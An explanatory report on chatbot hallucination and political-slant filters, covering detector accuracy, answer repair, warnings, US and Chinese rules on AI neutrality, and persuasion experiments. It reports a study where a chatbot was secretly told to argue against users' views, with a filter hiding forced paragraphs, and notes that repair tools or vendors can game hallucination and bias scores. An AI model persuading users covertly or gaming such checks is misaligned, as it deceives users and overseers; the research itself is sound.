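BAFE meets this condition. It accepts a fact if a Wikipedia page supports it and searches Google only for the others. A "supported" verdict is usually right, while an "unsupported" one may only mean that the page doesn't cover the fact. For example, the page about the actor Lanny Flaherty doesn't name the director of *The Devil's Advocate*, but the film's page does. On 786 facts from biographies, BAFE agreed with the majority of three human checkers 89% of the time, versus 84% for SAFE and 70% for FActScore. Zhao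 and colleagues think BAFE beat SAFE partly because search results are short snippets that can mislead the judge. *ElementCheck* (2026) describes another tool, FaStFact, that skips the search when a preliminary check is confident enough.

HaluGate saves work by skipping requests that don't ask for facts. vLLM reports a 72.2% efficiency gain when about 35% of requests are non-factual. Skipping these can hardly save more than 35% of the detector's work unless they are unusually long, so the reported gain probably includes other savings, such as from skipping factual questions for which no tool returned data.

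Rathmayr and colleagues tried a cascade of two detectors that did worse than averaging their scores. A version of LettuceDetect with extra text features scored every answer first. If its score was neither clearly low nor clearly high, the Grounding Probe's score replaced it. Compared with LettuceDetect alone, the cascade raised AUROC by 0.02 to 0.03 but lowered the best achievable F1 by 0.03 to 0.04. Averaging the two scores for every answer improved both measures.

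The cascade failed because it mixed scores on two different scales. Answers that the first stage settled kept scores near zero, while the probe's scores spread across the middle of the range, so no single threshold worked for both groups. Separate thresholds, or recalibrating both scores on the same answers, might fix this. But the cascade could save little time, because the probe takes about as long as the detector it follows. Skipping the probe for about half of the answers would save roughly a tenth of a second on average, even with the largest observer.

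### Withholding the answer or trying again

The simplest response to an alarm is to withhold the answer. Bedrock replaces a blocked answer with a message the developer wrote in advance. This protects the user from the error but tells them nothing about their question. In the abstention experiment described earlier, withholding removed most of the wrong answers but also more than half of the right ones.

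Automated Reasoning checks report which rule an answer breaks or which assumption it leaves unstated, but they never block the answer. The application can then show the answer, have the model rewrite it, or ask the user for more information. Asking the user suits a question such as "When is the deadline to fix my signature?", which has no correct answer until the user names a state. Each new answer needs another check, and AWS charges for every check whatever the result.

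Regenerating an answer without such feedback is risky if the model tends to repeat its mistake. Suppose it gives the wrong deadline every time, in slightly different words, and the detector has an independent 80% chance of catching each version. The chance that at least one of three attempts gets through is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, compared with 20% for a single attempt. An operator should therefore limit the number of retries and give the model the correct passage or the rule it broke.

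### Deleting, replacing and rewriting claims

Mulakkayala and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on repair. They took 916 RAGTruth answers that a detector had flagged and split them into 7,926 claims, of which their verifier found 3,014 unsupported. One version of the repair deleted the unsupported claims, another replaced them with text from the source where it could, and a third had a small language model rewrite them. A final check rejected replacements that contained names, dates or numbers missing from the source, or that still lacked support. Three language models then judged whether each answer contained a hallucination.

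| | Original | Deleting | Replacing | Rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims kept | 100% | 62% | 72% | 79% |
| Answers judged faulty by Qwen | 94% | 54% | 62% | 65% |
| Answers judged faulty by Llama | 91% | 65% | 69% | 71% |
| Answers judged faulty by Gemma | 99% | 95% | 96% | 98% |

All three judges ranked deletion the most effective, but it also removed the most text. The judges' percentages are unreliable. Qwen rated as clean only 26% of the answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked clean, and Gemma only 2%.

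Rewriting failed for most of the 3,014 claims. The model proposed 1,686 rewrites, and 913 passed the final check. The software replaced another 459 claims with source text and deleted the remaining 1,642.

Some repairs that passed were also bad. One answer described a restaurant's ambiance as "classy and casual, with upscale and trendy elements". The replacement method swapped in a sentence from the source calling the menu "too scattered and overwhelming". The new sentence is grounded, but it changes the subject and turns praise into a complaint, and the study still counts it as retained text.

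The repairs also changed answers that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as clean. These made up 176 of the 916 flagged answers, and the software edited 83.5% of them. On average, deletion removed a quarter of their text and rewriting removed a tenth. Some of the edits may have been justified, since other researchers found many faults that the annotators had missed.

This problem would be worse in most live applications. Across the full test set, the detector flagged 78.5% of faulty answers and 10% of clean ones. If the same rates held where 5% of answers were faulty, about two thirds of the answers the software edited would have been sound. Nobody has tested whether readers find the repaired answers more useful. Mulakkayala and colleagues warn that a system can improve its hallucination score by deleting more.

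### Warnings

A warning leaves the answer intact and relies on the user to check it. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviews research through June 2026 on whether users do check. Its main table covers 18 studies of tasks such as shopping, medical questions and quizzes. The review distinguishes between doubting an answer, checking it and acting on it, which researchers often confuse. Nearly all the studies measured whether users acted on the answer, and few measured doubt directly.

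General warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one trial, the notice "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another study, a warning about AI as a source lowered people's trust in AI generally but did not reduce the influence of specific false claims. Similarly, *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw chatbots that flatter their users, but none of the three labels tested significantly changed how sure people were that they were in the right.

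More specific cues worked better. Source citations reduced reliance on wrong answers, probably because they made checking easier, while explanations without sources increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Telling people where a system tends to fail helped them find its errors in three kinds of task. A filter that marks the incorrect words can give such a cue, for example by placing "the state's website lists November 8" beside the wrong date, with a link.

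Even specific warnings can make people distrust good answers. In an experiment with 400 people, a disclaimer, highlighting of uncertain words, and advice that left users to work out the answer each reduced overreliance in at least some conditions, but they generally did not help people tell good advice from bad. Since most of a filter's alarms may be false, highlighting could make people trust correct answers less than they should.

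Blanchard and colleagues point out that studies of real company chatbots are rare, so the effects in live use are uncertain. They also doubt that a disclaimer gives a company much legal protection. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible for its chatbot's misleading information even though the correct information was elsewhere on the airline's website.

### Sending answers to a person

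Human review suits emails and reports better than live chat, where the user is waiting. It also takes a lot of time. If 5% of answers are faulty, the example detector from the previous section flags 13,500 of 100,000 answers, of which 4,000 are faulty. At two minutes each, reviewing all 13,500 would take 450 hours.

Reviewers may also stop checking properly. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) reports that checking AI output can take up the time the tools save. It cites a March 2026 paper that found service workers skipped this checking mainly because nobody was paying attention to the errors. Lawyers have a professional duty to verify their filings, yet a public database cited by Blanchard and colleagues listed 1,434 legal cases involving AI hallucinations by May 2026. An operator could mix known errors into the review queue and measure how many the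 reviewers catch.

Datadog's detector monitors applications in use, so a company can follow up by contacting the people who received a wrong answer. The correction would come too late for someone who has already acted on the answer, but a voter who was told the wrong date ("November 10") in October could still get it in time.

### Correct, vague and missing answers

A stricter detector usually withholds more good answers, and the wording of a judge's prompt can matter as much as its threshold. Biswas and Vernier tested GPT-4o on RAGTruth with two prompts. Patronus AI's prompt gave a precision of 91% and a recall of 68%, and Datadog's gave 79% and 83%. Datadog's prompt had the higher F1, but these figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 12% of good answers, compared with 4% for the other prompt. Datadog also lets customers flag only contradictions and ignore claims that the source doesn't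 mention. This would avoid flagging many true statements, such as background a chatbot adds from general knowledge.

Filtering can also reward vague answers. Zhao and colleagues asked GPT-4o for biographies of different lengths, and the share of correct facts fell from 94.5% at 100 words to 90.5% at 500, mainly because the model used up its most reliable knowledge. A developer can therefore reduce alarms by making the chatbot give less information.

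A score that also counts how much an answer says can detect this. Rajendhran and colleagues compute an F1 score from precision, the share of an answer's claims that the evidence supports, and recall, the number of claims divided by a typical number and capped at 1. Suppose a typical answer makes 20 claims. An answer with 5 claims, all correct, has a precision of 1, a recall of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40, while one with 20 claims, 18 of them correct, has an F1 of 0.95. F1 should not be the only measure, because in a medical answer the two wrong claims could matter more than the 18 correct ones.

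Withholding answers on political topics can look biased. A slant judge that leans to one side can cause this, but so can a groundedness filter. If a chatbot's documents cover the case for stricter gun laws in more detail than the case against, the filter will flag more claims as unsupported in answers that argue against stricter laws, even if those claims are true. A user who asks for both cases may see only that the chatbot gave the first and withheld the second.

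An operator can check for this by comparing how often the filter blocks answers to mirrored requests. The comparison needs a large sample. Even with 500 requests on each side, the difference between block rates of 8% and 12% would be barely statistically significant.

### Filtering or fixing the cause

When errors are common, a better model usually helps more than a filter. In RAGTruth's test set, 55.8% of Mistral-7B's answers contained a hallucination, compared with 9.3% of GPT-4's. The table adds a detector with 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate, and assumes that the filter withholds every answer it flags.

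| | Mistral-7B with filter | GPT-4 without filter | GPT-4 with filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers withheld | 49% | 0% | 17% |
| Faulty share of answers shown | 22% | 9% | 2% |

The better model without a filter beats the weaker one with a filter on both counts. Adding the filter to GPT-4 reduces errors further, but more than half of the answers the filter withholds are sound. Both models date from 2023, and current ones make fewer mistakes, so the choice is now more often whether to add a filter to a good model.

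Better sources can help both the chatbot and the filter. OpenAI tested its document-searching judge on 150 true and 150 false statements about three companies. As the document collection grew from 1 to 105 megabytes, mostly through the addition of unrelated financial documents, the default model's AUROC fell from 0.914 to 0.802. GPT-5 showed no such decline, but three of the four models did worse with the largest collection than with the smallest. OpenAI advises customers to use short, authoritative sources. Removing outdated pages also prevents errors that a groundedness filter cannot detect.

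Political bias is usually better fixed in the model, because a live filter can't detect a lean that shows only across many answers. The training by Phan and colleagues, described earlier, reduced slant and made answers more helpful, whereas blocking slanted answers would have left users with fewer answers.

A more accurate model does not guarantee better decisions. Blanchard and colleagues describe a trial in which 1,298 people used chatbots to work through medical scenarios. The models alone identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases, but people using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, no better than people using their usual resources. A filter that only checks the chatbot's statements would miss most of this gap.

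Filters are most useful where the operator cannot retrain the model, an error would do serious harm, and the correct answer is easy to state. A voting assistant built on another company's model is a good example. If a court changes a deadline in October, the operator can update the filter's rule the same day, without waiting for a model that has learned the new date.

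## Who decides what a truth or neutrality filter enforces?

Someone has to decide how a housing agency's chatbot should respond when a user asks whether landlords discriminate against Black applicants. It could report the research on discrimination, present that research as one side of a dispute, or decline to answer. A filter then applies that decision to every user.

Four parties could decide what a filter enforces. The model's developer can build its own idea of neutrality into training and filters, as OpenAI and Anthropic do. The business or agency that deploys the model can choose the detector, the threshold and the source documents. Users could pick from filters with different settings. A government can set the standard by law, or write it into the contract when it buys a model. The US government has tried using contracts since 2025, and its drafts show how hard it is to write neutrality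 terms that a company can meet.

### The US government as a customer

President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), on July 23, 2025. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models developed under two "Unbiased AI Principles". The first, truth-seeking, requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. The second, ideological neutrality, requires them to be nonpartisan tools that don't manipulate answers in favor of "ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion). The order applies only to government purchases, and states that the government should be hesitant to regulate models in the private market.

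The neutrality principle has a large exception. Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's output unless those judgments are "prompted by or otherwise readily accessible to the end user". A chatbot can therefore write a one-sided essay on gun control if a user asks for one. The order also lets vendors meet the transparency part of the principle by disclosing documents such as test results or the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question.

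The two principles can also conflict. The order lists "systemic racism" and "unconscious bias" among the concepts it associates with DEI. If the housing chatbot reports good evidence that landlords discriminate, one official could call the answer truthful and another ideological.

In December 2025, the Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) gave agencies instructions for applying the order. Agencies must ask every vendor for an acceptable use policy, a summary document such as a model card, guidance for users, and a way to report answers that violate the principles. They may ask for more, including the kinds of output the vendor's filters restrict and the results of bias tests, such as those with paired political prompts. Resellers may have to disclose any filters or classifiers they have added. The memo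 doesn't require a runtime filter, but a vendor that uses one may have to explain what it blocks. In the legal publication Lawfare, Hickok (2026) criticized the memo for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak scrutiny of existing contracts.

### From "ensure" to "reasonable efforts"

The General Services Administration (GSA), which handles much of the government's purchasing, spent most of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Its first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March, and the wording then changed twice.

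| Version | What the contractor must do | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| March draft | Make "commercial efforts to ensure" compliance | Bans favoring "ideological dogmas", with DEI as the example |
| June draft | "Ensure" compliance | Drops DEI but keeps the ban, and lists ways to break it |
| Final clause, autumn | Use "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity | Drops the ban on embedding partisan judgments |

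Under the March draft, a model also could not refuse a government request on the basis of the vendor's own discretionary policies. The government could run automated tests for bias and truthfulness on its own benchmarks without having to show them to the vendor. Keeping the benchmarks secret makes it harder to train a model to pass the tests, but it also means the vendor doesn't know what the government counts as biased.

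Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the June draft, reports that GSA withdrew a license to use a vendor's system for any lawful purpose. But GSA made the neutrality terms stricter, and Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* calls them the one area where GSA strengthened the obligation. According to Venable (2026), another law firm, the draft prohibited contractors from intentionally introducing partisan judgments through training data, fine-tuning, system prompts or the documents a model retrieves. A groundedness filter would have enforced any slant in the retrieved documents.

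Companies objected that they could not promise this. *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns, comments show* (Will, 2026) describes more than 75 comments on the draft. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement, a contractors' group, wrote that firms reselling or hosting a model generally cannot guarantee its neutrality. Palantir called it irrational to hold a platform responsible for every aspect of another company's "probabilistic AI system". Some companies complained that terms such as "unbiased AI principles" were vague. The Business Software Alliance asked GSA to require only commercially reasonable efforts and to recognize that government customers share the responsibility.

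These objections are commercially motivated, but they also have technical merit. A model's output is partly random, so a vendor cannot promise that every answer will be accurate, let alone balanced. An agency can also add its own instructions and documents after buying the model, and the vendor cannot control any slant in those.

GSA issued the final clause at the end of September as a deviation from its own regulations, which let it skip formal rulemaking for now. The clause mostly drops the phrase "unbiased AI principles", according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must use reasonable efforts to design, train and configure a model to prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and the model must acknowledge uncertainty. *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley, says the clause takes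 effect on October 19 and overrides conflicting terms in a vendor's policies.

The government kept considerable power. It can run automated assessments for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. It can suspend a model at any time, whereas the June draft tied suspension to unresolved performance issues. An agency that dislikes a model's politics therefore has less need to prove that the vendor broke a neutrality rule. If the agency terminates the contract for cause, the vendor's liability for the cost of removing the model is capped at 25% of the order.

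Contractors must also report, within seven days, any change that materially increases biased output or makes answers less truthful. To comply, a vendor would have to measure bias before and after each update. Large changes are easy to detect, but small ones can take thousands of answers. The choice of test matters even more, because the same model can do well on one test of even-handedness and badly on another, as GPT-5.5 did. A vendor could therefore pass its own assessment and fail the government's.

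Critics of the earlier drafts were relieved but still had concerns. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist at George Washington University, says the cuts were made because the requirement was unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, doesn't know what "unsolicited ideological content" means and worries that officials could use it to exclude vendors over content they dislike. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology sees less room for political misuse than before, but still some.

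The original principles remain in force elsewhere in the government. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports on an October 20 memo that calls compliance with them mandatory. The memo also gives contracting staff templates for requesting documents and writing contracts, which they can adapt to the risk of each purchase. A company that sells the same chatbot to the Pentagon and to a civilian agency may have to meet two differently worded standards.

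### A law that requires official positions

China regulates the chatbots offered to the public, not only those the state buys. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". They prohibit false information, as well as content that incites subversion of state power or damages the country's image. A filter that enforces these rules will sometimes have to block true statements. An accurate account of the army's killing of protesters in Beijing in 1989 would meet the US standard of truth-seeking, but a Chinese provider would take a serious legal risk if it let its chatbot give one.

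The US rules don't require a model to repeat the government's position on any subject. But both systems let officials decide what counts as ideological, and a vendor that wants to keep a large contract may avoid topics that could annoy them. The Office of Management and Budget also lets agencies ask vendors about changes they made to a model to comply with the rules of any non-federal government, including US states and foreign countries.

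### Three ways to assign the decision

A few companies supply the most widely used chatbots, and any of them can change its product's politics overnight. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* gives an example from July 2025. When a user asked Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, to name the biggest threat to Western civilization, it answered "misinformation and disinformation". Musk apologized for the "idiotic response" and promised to fix it in the morning. The next day's version answered "sub-replacement fertility rates". Someone who saw only the second answer could not have known about the change. Supporters of enforced neutrality can argue that an outside standard would expose such edits. Their case is strongest for public services, because people cannot switch tax offices the way they can switch chatbots.

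The main reply is that enforcement moves the same power to whoever holds office. The 2025 order gives DEI as its example of dogma, and a later administration could name a different one. Brookings argues that the order promotes conservative values under the guise of neutrality. A regulator could reduce this risk by publishing its test questions and having raters from both parties score the answers, although developers can more easily train models to pass a published test.

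Leaving the decision to developers keeps government officials out of it. Developers are also best able to correct a political lean, because they control the training. They can try different approaches, and customers who dislike the result can leave. In Brookings' tests of seven chatbots, the mainstream products other than Grok had not moved noticeably to the right despite pressure from Washington. This is weak evidence that developers are independent of the government, because the tests used 2025 models and political quizzes, whose results depend on how researchers give them.

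But Grok is also an example of developer discretion, and customers can leave only if they notice the slant. Developers mostly test their own models for bias. Brookings points out that OpenAI and Anthropic have published too little about their bias tests for outsiders to know whether a company could game them, and calls for a shared standard that third parties can check.

If users chose their own filters, a conservative and a liberal could each pick one they trust, and neither would have to accept the other's idea of balance. Brookings warns that this would divide people further, since users tend to prefer models that agree with them. The partisan products it tested also worked poorly. Gab's Arya gave inconsistent responses to 42.5% of 80 questions when asked each one three times. Truth Search, from Truth Social, cited only a few outlets, all conservative, but landed on the left in both quizzes,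 so its sources were a poor guide to the slant of its answers.

Letting users choose a filter's settings makes more sense for political slant than for factual accuracy. Two people can reasonably want gun control discussed differently, but both need the correct voting deadline. A business that deploys a chatbot could let users adjust how the chatbot presents political arguments while keeping the checks on dates, quotations and statistics the same for everyone.

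### How much covert slant changes people's minds

The case for outside control depends partly on whether a company could change users' political opinions without their noticing. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested this with 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota. Participants used the researchers' own chatbot platform for four weeks before the experiment. For the next eight weeks, one group used an ordinary chatbot. A second group's chatbot had secret instructions to argue against each person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject arose naturally. The third group used the ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

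| | Eight weeks of covert persuasion | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion, standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for a $1,500 monthly payment | 1 point | 21 points |
| 95% confidence interval for that shift | −1.6 to 3.7 points | 16.9 to 24.9 points |
| Typical length of the passages naming basic income | 54 words | 212 words |

Lack of opportunity explains part of the difference. The covert chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of its users never saw it mentioned, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to the platform. But even among people who received the argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. People whose habits gave the chatbot more chances to raise the topic heard the argument more often but did not change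 their views more.

A passing remark is probably only weakly persuasive. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters and professional canvassers largely because it could supply more information quickly, which is hard to do in a passing remark. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that the large effects in studies have not appeared in real use.

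The lasting effect of an open conversation may be smaller than the 21-point figure, which Velez and colleagues measured immediately afterwards. In a separate test on the same platform, a chatbot that praised social media moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and the effect had fallen to 0.10 three weeks later.

### What the experiment means for slant filters

Velez and colleagues' results suggest that missing one mildly slanted remark does little harm to public opinion, though they didn't test a filter meant to catch slant. Under the threshold rule described earlier, when misses do less harm, a higher threshold and fewer interruptions are justified. False alarms would also be common, since only about 22% of the example detector's alarms would be correct if it scored whole conversations with the covert chatbot. Real precision might be lower, because a short argument about basic income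 can be accurate and politely worded.

The results don't show that political slant is harmless. The researchers tested only one issue, on which few Americans have firm views, and used only a restrained instruction in the system prompt. They did not test retraining the model to persuade, biased sources, or a general lean over several years. They expect smaller effects on more polarized issues, but note that even a small shift could matter in a close election. A public agency may also want its chatbot to treat political views evenly whether or not the answers change anyone's vote.

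Open persuasion is stronger and easier for a filter to recognize, but the user may have asked for it. Opportunities for open persuasion seem fairly rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's figures for late September 2026, when about 5.75% of US conversations with Claude touched on politics, policy or social issues, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

Enforcing accuracy may do more good than enforcing balance when the persuasion relies on falsehoods. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 3,996 Americans discussed conspiracy theories with models that argued for or against them. The models could substantially raise belief as well as lower it, but telling them to give only accurate information made them far worse at promoting the theories. The experiment tested an instruction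 rather than a runtime filter, so it doesn't show that a fact-checking filter would work equally well. Such a filter would also do little about persuasion on basic income, where both sides can make their case with true statements.

Users' own reactions offer only limited protection against covert slant. People in the covert group rated the chatbot about 0.12 standard deviations more biased than the control group did, and were less willing to recommend it or keep using it. They did not use it noticeably less during the experiment, but the researchers were paying them to have at least ten conversations a week.

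If a chatbot's own company is trying to persuade users, a filter the company controls offers them no protection and could even help the company. In the experiment, a small Claude model checked whether each mention of basic income seemed natural or forced, and the software deleted forced closing paragraphs before the user saw them, which made the persuasion harder to notice.

Velez and colleagues recommend independent audits that put the same prompts to a chatbot repeatedly and look for answers that become more political. An auditor reading random conversations with their covert chatbot would need to read about 87 to have a 95% chance of seeing one mention of basic income. Asking the chatbot directly about jobs, welfare and automation would find the pattern much faster, but only if the auditor already suspected which issue the company cared about.
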